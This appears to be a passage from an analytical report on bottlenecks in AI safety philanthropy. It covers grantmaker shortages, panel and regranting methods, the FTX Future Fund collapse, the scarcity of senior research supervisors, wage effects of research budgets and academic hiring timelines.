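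But the money a new hire moves overstates the difference the hire makes. Colleagues would have made some of those grants anyway, presumably starting with the best ones. By Muehlhauser's own account, the money would otherwise be spent a year later, so the loss is a delay. If we again assume a one-in-three chance that next year's research will come too late to matter, delaying $30 million by a year is about as bad as losing $10 million outright, which is still a lot for one vacancy.

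Hazell adds that more grantmakers would attract more money, because donors give more readily when someone can find and check projects for them. He gives no figures for this, and he was trying to interest readers in the job. He does give figures on hiring, taken from old versions of Coefficient's staff list. The number of programme staff working on catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, and programme staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26 to 36 percent a year. If AI safety funding more than triples in 2026, as the estimates imply, hiring at that later rate would leave each grantmaker with about two and a half times as much money to give out as in 2025.

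### A closed call and an unfilled team

Coefficient closed its call for AI governance proposals on 25 January 2026. It had hoped to keep the call open indefinitely, but had warned that it might have to pause if it lacked the staff to evaluate proposals. There was no quota, and Coefficient intended to fund every proposal above its bar. The call covered six subjects, from technical tools for enforcing AI rules to law and international agreements, and first grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year.

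Coefficient closed the call to free staff for active grantmaking, though Muehlhauser later wrote that he would rather have had enough people to do both. Hazell says that while he was at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar get rejected, or wait too long in the queue, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Closing the call shortened the queue by keeping new applicants out. Coefficient may have gained more from the projects its staff started instead, but it hasn't published a comparison.

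Muehlhauser says that Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than it planned to in a hiring round, even though the value of staff time should make hiring easy to justify. Strong candidates turn down its offers, and often nobody else in the round meets its standard. It won't lower that standard, partly because new staff take up managers' time, which is also scarce.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked Hazell why charities couldn't simply hire some of the many bright young people who want grantmaking jobs. Hazell replied that Coefficient has little trouble attracting them but lacks people with perhaps six or more years of experience who can manage others and build teams. Organisations are also cautious about giving someone influence over large sums, because a busy manager can't check a grantmaker's judgement as easily as a researcher's paper. Hazell thought Coefficient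 had probably also hired too slowly.

Muehlhauser disagreed with part of this. He said that general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and that four of his team had joined at that stage and directed a lot of money in grants within 18 months. Another reader noted that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. But Muehlhauser could take on only so many new graduates before he needed more managers.

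The recruitment annoyed many readers. Coefficient extended its May deadline because it had too few applications, and in June a disappointed applicant posted a rejection email which said that more than 1,500 people had applied. The shortage may still have been real, because the round also covered biosecurity and nobody outside Coefficient knows how many applicants were any good. But it is a shortage of people who meet a standard that Coefficient sets.

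As an invented example, suppose a candidate just below the hiring standard would place $30 million in the first year, in grants worth 20 percent less per dollar than a regular colleague's. Those grants would be worth as much as $24 million of normal grants now. Holding the money for a year, with a one-in-three chance of being too late, would be worth $20 million, so hiring is better by $4 million. But if a manager who moves $50 million a year has to spend a fifth of her time on the newcomer, $10 million of her own grants are delayed by a year, which loses about $3.3 million in value. That removes almost all of the gain, and if the newcomer's grants were 30 percent worse, hiring would be a mistake. Muehlhauser's refusal to hire below the standard is therefore defensible in principle. It is harder to defend if newcomers improve quickly, as his own examples suggest, because training takes one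 year and the benefit lasts for several.

### The argument of May 2026

Alexander was also the sceptic who said that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why good organisations can still have funding gaps, which address part of Alexander's argument. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the previous year, so it had not overlooked them.

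Alexander's claim that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's part-time evaluators must be doing either easy work or harm is also wrong, because a grant can do good and still fall below Coefficient's bar. Both funders can therefore be acting sensibly. The fund's record also doesn't show that it is easy to place $10 million with each of the five organisations that Alexander thought could absorb $50 million in total. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1.13 million for Palisade, $783,000 for Tarbell, $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS, and doesn't list Apollo. These grants total $2.75 million, though the fund had only $34 million for everyone.

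Muehlhauser's best reply was that most of his team's new staff time would go to strategy and active grantmaking, which as far as he knew the Survival and Flourishing Fund hardly does. He gave no comparable reply about renewals, although two of his four reasons came down to a lack of staff time for them. Established groups with long records are the easiest for a part-time evaluator to assess, and he didn't explain why Coefficient couldn't hire a few part-time evaluators for renewals. He suspected that the fund's evaluators lacked information that had made him pessimistic about some grantees. A reader replied that Coefficient could share it with them.

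Marcus Abramovitch doubted the shortage of grantmakers for a different reason. He extrapolated from earlier counts to about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and assumed 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers each. If the average organisation has about ten people, each grantmaker would have fewer than three organisations to look after. He also noted that many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants.

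A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with the number of people who could work on safety if funded. The second point is right, since a field may have few workers per grantmaker only because funders have not yet built it. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and thought a surplus of money might equally mean that some grantmakers should do safety work themselves.

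His figures suggest a more serious problem for Coefficient than the one he raised, which is that the field may be too small to absorb a billion dollars a year. If a safety worker costs $200,000 a year, as in the first section's example, all 1,400 cost $280 million, and a billion dollars would pay for 5,000. Higher salaries, computing and multi-year grants would absorb some of the difference, but probably not all of it. In that case, more grantmakers can keep spending well only if they bring new people into the field, so the argument for hiring them depends on active grantmaking.

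Aaron Scher made a similar point in July. He argued that if there were many strong applicants and plenty of money, a few grantmakers could approve most proposals quickly. He thought the field actually had plenty of money but few strong applicants, so extra evaluators would have little to evaluate. In that case, hiring more would make sense only if active grantmaking worked, and he had seen no convincing evidence that it did.

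Hazell's queue of good proposals shows that Scher was partly wrong about the applicants, but Scher has the stronger argument on active grantmaking. Its supporters cite successes, such as a $250,000 grant in 2019 to the student project that became MATS, and Hazell says that many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to publish. Nobody has published how many attempts failed, or what the founders would have done without the grant. The method may well be as good as its supporters believe, but outsiders can't verify that from the published evidence.

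### Why not investigate less?

A reader called Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly. A funder that did this would keep the same funding bar but accept more mistakes, whereas lowering the bar would mean knowingly funding weaker projects.

Suppose each proposal asks for $500,000, and half of them would return 10 units of value per dollar while the other half would return 2. A careful grantmaker examines 20 proposals a year and always judges correctly, while a quick one examines 80 and judges four out of five correctly.

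| | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals examined | 20 | 80 |
| Good projects funded | 10 | 32 |
| Weak projects funded | 0 | 8 |
| Money spent | $5M | $20M |
| Total value (millions of units) | 50 | 168 |
| Value per dollar | 10 | 8.4 |
| Total if weak projects return −30 per dollar | 50 | 40 |

When staff time is short and money is plentiful, the quick grantmaker does over three times as much good, despite funding eight weak projects. If the funder had only $5 million, the careful grantmaker would do more good, with 50 million units against 42 million. So thorough investigation makes sense when money is tight, but it reduces the good a funder can do when money is plentiful and staff time is short.

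The last row reflects the main objection, which is that some grants do harm, for instance by speeding up dangerous research or by discrediting a cause with politicians. In this example, the careful grantmaker does better only if a weak project does almost three times as much harm per dollar as a good project does good. Harm on that scale may be rare, but it is conceivable in AI. One participant in the discussion cited Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked terrible in hindsight.

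Buhl had guessed the answer might be that active grants were better, but doubted it because it is hard to pass a vision on to a founder. Muehlhauser doesn't seem to have replied. Hazell wrote in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. Coefficient's move to a single approval for most grants fits his impression. Buhl's objection largely succeeded, since funders were starting to act on it, whatever they said about hiring.

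### Panels, regrantors and scorecards

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has hardly any permanent evaluators. For its 2025 round it recruited twelve temporary "recommenders" and used a method called the S-process, short for simulation process. Each recommender states, for every application, how valuable the first dollar would be and how quickly the value falls as the organisation receives more. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the fund distributes, makes similar judgements about how much to defer to each recommender. Software then calculates how much each applicant should receive, and Tallinn can make final adjustments.

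A recommender with $800,000 might think the first dollar to one group is worth 10 units and the first dollar to another is worth 6, with the value of the next dollar falling by 1 unit for every $100,000 a group receives. The first $400,000 goes to the first group, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6. The two groups then split the rest equally. The first ends up with $600,000 and the second with $200,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 4 units.

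The recommenders don't have to agree, which avoids a lot of discussion and protects unusual projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, received $1.56 million on the advice of one group of three recommenders, while the six in the main group would have given it $46,000.

The round recommended $34.33 million, well above the expected $10 million to $20 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts 89 recipients. The total comes to about $2.9 million for each of the twelve recommenders. Alexander, who has done the job, says it takes a month or two. If that means full-time work, the twelve contributed one to two years of labour in total, and the fund placed $17 million to $34 million per full-time year. Coefficient's grantmakers place about as much or more, so part-time panels don't obviously save labour. The panels' advantage is that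 they use people who would never take a permanent job as grantmakers.

Panels can be slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its rounds take six to eight months, longer than a typical grant takes at Coefficient. To make up for this, the fund lets trusted individuals approve small "speculation grants" at any time, and most organisations have the money within a month of approval. It paid out about $6.7 million this way in connection with the 2025 round. Another $9.7 million of the recommended total depended on the recipients finding matching donations elsewhere, so other donors did part of the judging.

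Regranting spreads the work of evaluation even more widely. A regrantor often already knows the applicant and can decide within days on a sum too small to interest a large funder. Regrantors also favour people they know, so the funder still has to check for conflicts of interest and possible harm. Small grants are valuable for getting new people started, but Manifund would need to make more than 1,100 grants at its 2025 average of about $26,000 to place $30 million. Lightcone Commons is too new to have a comparable record. Coefficient has an internal form of regranting, in which certain senior staff can spend from a small pool without the standard approval.

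Governments and many traditional foundations publish criteria with points for each, send applications to independent reviewers, average the scores and fund the highest-ranked applications. A reader of Muehlhauser's post who was familiar with space technology grants said that using part-time outside reviewers in this way was the standard solution to a shortage of evaluators. He also thought that 28 workers per grantmaker was low compared with other fields, some of which handle 75-page applications.

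Scoring would suit AI safety best where applications are similar, as in a call for academic research projects. Applicants would know what the funder wanted, and unsuccessful ones could see why they were rejected. Scoring works less well for a new organisation whose value depends on its founder, and it can't make up for a lack of proposals. Independent experts are also in short supply. Coefficient reserved the right to use outside advisers in its governance call, and warned that this might delay replies because the advisers had little time.

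### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. With about four full-time staff, they planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion if they found enough good projects.

The staff held a three-week open call that drew more than 1,700 applications. They also gave more than a hundred regrantors their own budgets, and checked the regrantors' choices mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm. In addition, they made large grants on their own initiative. By the end of June the Fund had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Regrantors accounted for 168 of these and the open call for 69. The other 25, which the staff chose themselves, took more than half the money.

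That comes to about $33 million per staff member in four months, or roughly $100 million a year. This is the top of the range that Muehlhauser promised new hires. A very small team can evidently commit money at that rate if it makes a few big grants and lets other people choose the small ones. Nobody learned whether the money was well spent, because the Fund lasted less than nine months.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. The Fund's staff had resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing, saying they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had promised. Some people had already left jobs, moved or started organisations because of those promises. Grantees who were still waiting for payment had to find other work or another funder. Open Philanthropy, the most likely one, invited them to apply but was raising its bar for funding.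 Grantees who had been paid had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would demand the money back. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, eventually agreed to return about $27 million. Nobody seems to have counted how many individuals lost income or regretted a change of career.

The donor's fraud caused the collapse, and slower grantmaking would not have prevented it, but it would have exposed fewer people. A funder that expands a field quickly asks people to make decisions that are hard to reverse, so it matters whether the money will still be there in two years. The Anthropic pledges carry the same risk, since the founders can revoke them and the shares can lose value. Funders can reduce the risk by promising only money they already hold and by paying early.

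### Lowering the bar, saving or hiring

A funder whose staff cannot place its whole budget can accept weaker grants, keep the money or hire. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a flexible budget, and in 2025 Tallinn went $14 million over the top of his range. Coefficient has been less willing to accept weaker projects. It has investigated less and made much larger grants, and it keeps the money it still can't place well while it tries to hire.

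Saving can be reasonable when a funder has too few people to evaluate grants. The money remains available, next year's staff will know more, and a reserve protects grantees if a donor stops giving. These benefits shrink if powerful AI arrives soon. They also shrink if the backlog grows, because a funder that saves $40 million this year will have to hire even more grantmakers to spend it next year.

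Lowering the bar takes effect immediately, and it seems the right choice for small grants to people with a good record. It does much less for the gaps that worry Muehlhauser, because nobody is writing proposals to fill them. It can also draw in people who will lose their funding when the funder raises the bar again, as happened after FTX.

Hiring is the only one of the three that adds capacity for both kinds of work, but it is slow. Approvers may need months to trust a new hire's judgement, and she needs a manager who could otherwise be making grants. Even doubling the staff every three years would fall far behind the growth in money. So hiring makes most sense for active grantmaking and for unfamiliar subjects, where a quick look is least reliable. Funders can hand much of the remaining work, especially renewals and small grants, to panels and regrantors now. Coefficient closed its governance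 call to free its own staff, but it could have kept the call open by passing the applications to panels or regrantors.

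## Too few senior researchers to supervise new ones

Most grant money pays salaries, so the number of people able to do the work limits how much a funder can spend well. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) is the most detailed public count of those people. He listed the organisations he could find and used their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications to guess how many full-time staff each had working on AI safety. He arrived at 604 technical researchers in 67 active organisations, and 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work in 49, up from his estimates of about 300 and 100 for 2022.

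### What the counts leave out

Readers thought McAleese's counts of 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind were too low. The count of 25 for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence may have been too high, since a member commenting on an earlier copy of the analysis said that perhaps a quarter of the people listed there worked on the risks of advanced AI. An academic pointed to a larger gap, because many university researchers work on safety without calling it that or joining a safety organisation, and McAleese had looked at few Chinese institutes.

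| Count | People | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese, technical, 2025 | 604 | Misses academics outside safety organisations and people who split their time |
| McAleese, non-technical, 2025 | 500 | Probably too high for institutes with broad interests |
| Technical, after a reader's correction | 900–1,200 | Assumes he is still missing as many people as he missed in the past |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | "several thousand" | Includes researchers at AI companies and universities, with no exact total |

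The reader made the correction because McAleese's figures for past years rose when he updated them. McAleese replied that a change of method explained part of the rise, so the correction may be too large. The 80,000 Hours figure comes second-hand from *Safety Research & Resources*, an unsigned wiki page. Abramovitch's assumption of 1,400 workers for 2026 is roughly McAleese's total plus another year's growth.

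McAleese estimates that technical staff grew by 21 percent a year between 2010 and 2025. This is probably too low, because he assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010, which inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower. His totals for 2022 and 2025 imply 26 percent a year, although some of that increase comes from organisations he had overlooked the first time. For non-technical staff he gives about 30 percent a year, but he fitted a straight line to the data, and a straight line does not grow by a constant percentage.

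Ryan Kidd of the MATS fellowship programme gives a similar figure in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), saying that "deployed research talent" is growing by 25 percent a year, but he doesn't explain how he measured it. The number of safety papers at major machine-learning conferences has grown much faster, by more than a hundred times between 2019 and 2026, which suggests that much of the growth is outside the organisations McAleese counted. Some of it may also come from researchers moving to a fashionable subject, and someone who publishes a safety paper isn't necessarily available for a grant.

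The best estimate seems to be that organisations devoted to AI safety are growing by 20 to 30 percent a year, while the first section's funding estimates more than triple between 2025 and 2026.

### Why the shortage is of senior people

None of these counts separates beginners from people who can direct research. A field that grows by 21 percent a year doubles in less than four years, so at least half of its members have been in it for less than four years. Some of these newcomers bring experience from other fields, but few know the subject well. If each of McAleese's 67 technical organisations has one or two people able to train others, the field has roughly 70 to 130 such people.

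A beginner can usually write code and run experiments, but it is harder to know which experiments are worth running, how large a project to attempt and when to abandon it. Researchers call this judgement research taste, and people mostly learn it by working with someone who has it. This takes hours of a senior researcher's week, and one who takes on too many juniors has too little time for each.

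John Teichman found a shortage of senior researchers to supervise new ones when he interviewed 23 people for MATS in the last three months of 2025. Most were founders, hiring managers or leaders of teams and programmes. MATS chose their organisations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, for-profit safety firms, funders and government bodies. Fewer of the interviewees worked on governance than on technical research, so the findings are less reliable for governance.

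The interviewees told Teichman that they had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them, even where they had the money. They therefore hired only people who could set their own research agenda and contribute immediately with little supervision. Because a bad hire would use up scarce senior time, they relied most on having worked with the candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. They gave little weight to university references because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

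Teichman reports his overall impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. MATS trains newcomers, so it has little to gain from reporting that employers struggle to absorb them, which makes the finding more believable. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* supports the finding. Managers in research, policy and communications wanted people who could lead work independently, and they accepted experience from outside AI safety because so few candidates had five years inside it.

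Training a beginner takes up senior researchers' time for a year or more, and then a rival or an AI company can hire the person away. Every employer would therefore rather recruit from the others, which is sensible for each of them but makes the shortage worse overall. Funders gain from a good supervisor whoever employs her, so they have more reason than any single employer to pay for training.

Supervision isn't always the limit. Some larger organisations told Teichman that they had room to take on more people but internal headcount rules prevented it. Demand for beginners may also fall as AI systems take over routine coding and experiments. Interviewees said that experienced engineers got far more out of these systems than juniors, who often accepted bad code.

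### Research managers

Some of a supervisor's work needs no research taste, such as tracking progress, noticing when a junior researcher is stuck or unhappy, settling authorship disputes and keeping the writing on schedule. A research manager can do this for several projects at once. MATS calls such people "Amplifiers" in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). Its 31 interviews showed that organisations of 10 to 30 staff gave them priority, while smaller ones mainly wanted researchers who could run experiments. Kidd later said on the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting them was the low-hanging fruit of field-building.

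The gain from hiring a manager depends on how much of the supervision the manager can take over. Suppose that two senior researchers can each spare 15 hours a week and that each trainee needs five. Together they can supervise six trainees. They then hire a manager who has 30 hours a week for trainees and can handle three of the five hours each one needs. The manager can help with ten trainees, who still need 20 of the 30 senior hours. The other ten hours are enough for two more trainees without the manager's help, so the total rises to 12. If the manager can take over only one of the five hours, the total rises to seven.

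Nobody seems to have measured this division of labour in AI safety. A commenter on Kidd's post with long experience at the Long-Term Future Fund thought MATS's biggest problem was that almost none of its staff were great researchers, and so found it harder to steer the programme. Another commenter said that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, because trainees drift towards easy, useless problems. These objections apply much less to managers who support a senior scientist than to managers who choose the research themselves.

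Few people seem to want the job, though money could partly change that. Kidd says that researchers get higher status and often higher pay than the people who build and run organisations. He runs such an organisation, so he has an interest in making this claim, but funders could test it cheaply by paying managers as much as researchers.

### How quickly supervisors can multiply

Training can be slow to relieve the shortage. In a hypothetical field with 100 supervisors, each takes on three new trainees a year. After three years, one trainee in five can supervise others, and the rest do useful work without becoming supervisors. The first year's 300 trainees would then add 60 supervisors after three years.

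If S(t) is the number of supervisors in year t, and a tenth of them leave each year, then

S(t) = 0.9 × S(t − 1) + 3 × 0.2 × S(t − 3)

The number of supervisors falls to 81 over the first two years because some leave and no new ones arrive. The first 60 new supervisors bring the total to 133 in the third year, and it reaches 205 after five years and 697 after ten. In the long run it grows about 27 percent a year, which is close to the estimates for the real field.

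| One number changes | Supervisors after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 205 | 697 |
| 10% of trainees become supervisors, not 20% | 132 | 248 |
| 30% become supervisors | 278 | 1,439 |
| Training takes four years, not three | 167 | 433 |
| Training takes two years | 331 | 1,464 |
| 15% of supervisors leave each year, not 10% | 174 | 529 |
| 5% leave each year | 240 | 917 |

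The number of supervisors is most sensitive to proportional changes in the length of training. Cutting training time by a third adds slightly more supervisors over ten years than raising the share of trainees who become supervisors by half, and it adds many more over five years. If training took six years, the field would have only 59 supervisors after five years, fewer than it started with. The rate at which people leave has the smallest effect, although higher pay affects it most directly.

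Doubling the number of trainees per supervisor from three to six would double the number of new supervisors, just as doubling the share who succeed would, because the formula multiplies the two. But if each of the six got half the attention and was half as likely to succeed, the field would gain nothing. The research manager matters because they may raise the number of trainees without lowering the share who succeed.

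The share who succeed is the least certain of these numbers. Fellowships record how many of their graduates stay in the field, but apparently nobody records how many go on to supervise. Money isn't in the formula, so a grant increases the number of supervisors only if it changes one of the four numbers, for instance by paying for a manager, keeping a supervisor from leaving or giving a promising trainee a team a year earlier.

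### Candidates without employers

The model also assumes that all 300 trainees find somewhere to work and gain experience. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn argued that the field was turning away most of its capable applicants. He had recently founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and admitted that this biased him. In one hiring round, far more people met a reasonable standard than Apollo could employ. He guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many capable people as jobs. The low figure counted people who could contribute within a month, and the high one included those who would need up to half a year with decent mentoring.

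Hobbhahn responded to the objection that there were too few mentors. He argued that every mentor starts as a junior, that many fairly junior people had managed teams elsewhere, and that many of the best mentors worked at large AI companies where they did little mentoring. New organisations would let people learn to supervise by doing it. He suggested that funders support groups of up to five people for a year at $100,000 to $300,000 per person, or at most $1.5 million per group. He thought little would be lost if half the groups failed, because their members would take new skills to other employers.

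In the model's terms, he was claiming that the delay is shorter and the share higher than employers believe. If he was right, employers' caution is slowing the supply of supervisors, and the table shows how much difference a year's delay can make.

Recent hiring gives him some support. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for one special-projects job, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to advance. Yet posts stayed open for months. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, and some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Kidd also discussed why the field remains hard to enter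 when so many organisations are hiring, in a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

Other evidence shows that some applicants look more qualified than they are. One organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, and a recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. A recruiter for METR once promised to fly people in for an interview, whatever their work history, if they did well on a test that METR gives to AI models, but nobody sent in a result. The interviews also mostly concern operations and other jobs outside research, and most of the interviewees were job-seekers who had responded to an earlier article by the same authors.

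Candidates also apply to several places, so employers who judge only from their own applicants overestimate the surplus. Suppose ten organisations each have one job and see 20 good candidates. If every good candidate applies to five of the organisations, there are 40 good people for the ten jobs. That is four per job instead of 20, though still within Hobbhahn's range.

The figures from MATS are harder to reconcile with a simple shortage of supervisors. Applications from would-be mentors are growing by 50 percent a year, twice as fast as Kidd's measure of deployed talent. MATS accepted 27 percent of them for its winter 2026 programme, down from all of them in summer 2022. So people willing to supervise for a few months are fairly plentiful, though MATS presumably rejected some because they weren't good enough and others because it had no room. Mentoring a fellow for three months is also a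 much smaller commitment than employing and training someone for several years.

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* criticises the lack of data on applicants' success rates and quality. Without that data, nobody can say how large the surplus Hobbhahn describes is, though a surplus of zero would be surprising given the hiring managers' accounts. But his remedy works best for people who could already supervise and don't, such as senior engineers at AI companies and some of the mentors MATS turns away. If a founder used to supervise three people elsewhere, the new organisation adds no supervision until it has trained a fourth.

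### What money does when researchers are scarce

Higher pay attracts more researchers, but slowly, because training them takes years. In the meantime, funders with more money compete for existing researchers. How much of a larger budget goes to raises depends on how strongly the number of researchers responds to higher pay. The table is for a field that spends its whole budget on salaries and then doubles that budget.

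| Rise in researchers for each 1% rise in pay | Pay after the budget doubles | Researchers after the budget doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | up 74% | up 15% |
| 1% | up 41% | up 41% |
| 4% | up 15% | up 74% |

Over a year or two, a field that depends on experienced supervisors is probably near the top row. Over a decade, it should move towards the bottom row as higher pay draws people into training.

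Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found that US federal research spending significantly raised scientists' wages. It used pay data from the Current Population Survey, a large regular survey of American households. Most research spending goes on salaries, and Goolsbee found that the supply of researchers responds little to pay. Wages rose most in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the study. This makes it less likely that a general boom in engineers' pay explains the result.

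Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If economists credit a programme with 150 units of extra research, it produced about 115 if their estimate is 30 percent too high and 100 if it is 50 percent too high. Higher pay would then account for about a quarter to a third of the apparent gain. Goolsbee also found that employers without government money had to pay more for the same scientists, which reduced private research.

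His result applies well to senior AI safety researchers, who are few and take years to train, and whose work gets more than half of its philanthropic money from one funder. It applies poorly to machine-learning engineers, because technology companies set their pay. Hundreds of thousands of dollars from a safety funder will not change what a good engineer earns, and a funder that can match that pay can hire as many engineers as it can supervise. More money can therefore buy engineering fairly quickly while mostly raising the pay of the senior researchers who direct it.

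Research spending can be a good investment even if it raises researchers' wages. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Fieldhouse and Mertens identified every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American federal agencies. They found that increases outside defence raised innovation and business productivity in the long run, with estimated returns of 140 to 210 percent. Goolsbee found the largest wage effects in defence, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But long-run gains are of little use to a funder who thinks next year's research may come too late.

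### A budget that doubled and then stopped

The United States Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, between 1998 and 2003. The government then held it roughly level, so inflation reduced its value. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) used this episode to predict what a similar increase would do in other sciences. They examined the market for biomedical researchers during and after the increase and found substantial adjustment problems. The extra money also did not fix the poor career prospects that deter young people from science.

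Some of the trouble is that multi-year grants commit future budgets. Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year on four-year grants of $1 million a year each. It has 100 grants running and makes 25 new ones each year. Its budget then doubles to $200 million and stays there. In the first year, 75 old grants are still running, so it can make 125 new ones. In each of the next three years, it is already paying for 175 grants and can make only 25 new ones. People who trained during the first year then look for their first grants when the funder is making only 25 a year, the same number as before its budget doubled, and many more people want one.

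Freeman and Van Reenen found that researchers submit more proposals when the number of grants rises and also, in the short run, when funders cut it, because people submit several to improve their chances. Both increases strain reviewers. A safety funder that expanded and then stopped would therefore leave its grantmakers with many proposals to review when it had the least money to give.

They recommend steady growth towards a chosen level of spending, and "bridge funding" to carry researchers through sudden changes. The NIH budget grew by about 15 percent a year during its doubling. Coefficient Giving's technical giving more than tripled in 2025 alone, so the warning applies more strongly to AI safety. But a private funder doesn't depend on an annual vote in Congress, so it can hold back part of a large gift and spread the rest over several years, which would have prevented the three lean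 years in the example.

They also recommend preferring a younger researcher to an equally good older one. A grant trains its recipient as well as paying for research, and a young scientist may have 20 years or more to use that training. This is the best argument for spending safety money on trainees, but it weakens as the time before powerful AI shortens. A funder that expects only five useful years should value a trainee mainly for the work she will do in those years, minus the senior researchers' time spent teaching her.

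### Competition from AI companies

Grant-funded organisations face the same problem as Goolsbee's private employers, who had to match wages that someone else's money had raised. They compete with AI companies, whose staff Kidd says have grown two- to threefold a year. BlueDot Impact says the organisations it spoke to have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries at large technology companies, so they look for people who care about more than pay. That narrows the field of candidates further, especially among senior people, whom the companies pay best.

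A supervisor who joins a company's safety team still works in AI safety, and McAleese would still count her. Some of the work is possible only there. Teichman's interviewees explained that outsiders can't study how to make a safety method work in a commercial product without harming the product's other abilities. But the supervisor no longer trains people for the nonprofits, and some critics think safety work inside the companies does more harm than good because it encourages staff to understate the risks.

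Suppose a funder can keep a supervisor at a nonprofit by adding $250,000 a year to her salary. She trains three people a year, so each training place saved costs about $83,000, and her own research continues as well. That is good value if she would otherwise have left. But if only one supervisor in five would have left and the funder can't tell which, it has to raise all five salaries, and each place saved costs about $417,000.

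A research manager on $200,000 a year looks cheaper. In the earlier example, the manager added six places, at about $33,000 each, if they could take over three of the five hours of weekly supervision. If they could take over only one hour, they added one place, at $200,000. Funders could find out which case is more realistic by paying for managers at a few organisations and counting the trainees. A manager is useful only where there is still a senior researcher to work with, so a funder may have to pay for both.

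## Grant sizes and lengths against the academic calendar

Many of the people who could supervise new safety researchers are university professors. They can rarely put a new person to work on a grant straight away, because universities admit doctoral students once a year and take months to hire anyone else. Safety funders want results soon, and many of their grants last a year or two at most. A laboratory can therefore have money it cannot spend well, even if its proposal was excellent and the professor has time to supervise.

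### From award to first results

The funder usually makes its agreement with the university, not the professor, and this step alone can take months. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has to establish that a foreign university is equivalent to an American charity. This can take up to 90 days, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Schmidt Sciences saves time by making many awards as gifts, which need only a simple letter.

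The university then takes a share for overhead, also called indirect costs, which pays for buildings, administration and other shared expenses. American universities negotiate a rate with the federal government, often between 50 and 60 percent of a project's direct costs. Schmidt Sciences limits overhead to 10 percent of the total award. Under that limit, a $1 million award leaves at least $900,000 for research, compared with about $645,000 if the university charged 55 percent on all direct costs. The university would usually charge $495,000 on $900,000 of research, so it gives up as much as $395,000. The actual loss is smaller because universities normally exempt tuition and large equipment from the charge, but some universities still dislike such awards.

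The professor can start recruiting only after that. American doctoral programmes mostly take applications in December, expect replies to their offers by 15 April and start in late August or September. British programmes usually start in October, and many scholarship deadlines fall in December or January, although a supervisor with her own funding can sometimes advertise later. Postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs, have finished a doctorate and work on temporary contracts. Professors can hire them at any time of year, but advertising, interviews, the candidate's notice period and a visa together often take about six months.

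The delay continues after researchers arrive. American doctoral students spend much of their first year on courses, and even an experienced postdoc needs some weeks to learn the laboratory's code and methods.

Academics raised these problems with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI systems and leads the Alignment Project. In August 2025, AISI published applicants' questions with its answers as *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). One applicant objected that starting within two weeks of the decision "does not allow time for recruitment of any researchers", and that any delay would leave less time for the project. Another asked whether to budget for postdocs or only for the professor's own time. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timelines and that it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason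 alone.

### What a student and a postdoc cost

| Person | Usual length | Cost a year before overhead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US doctoral student | 5–6 years | $53,000 | National Science Foundation fellowship: $37,000 to the student, $16,000 to the university |
| UK doctoral student | 3–4 years | £25,786 | Research councils' minimum for 2025–26: £20,780 to the student, £5,006 in fees |
| US postdoc | 1–3 years | about $81,000 | National Institutes of Health minimum pay of $62,232 in 2025, plus an assumed 30 percent for benefits |
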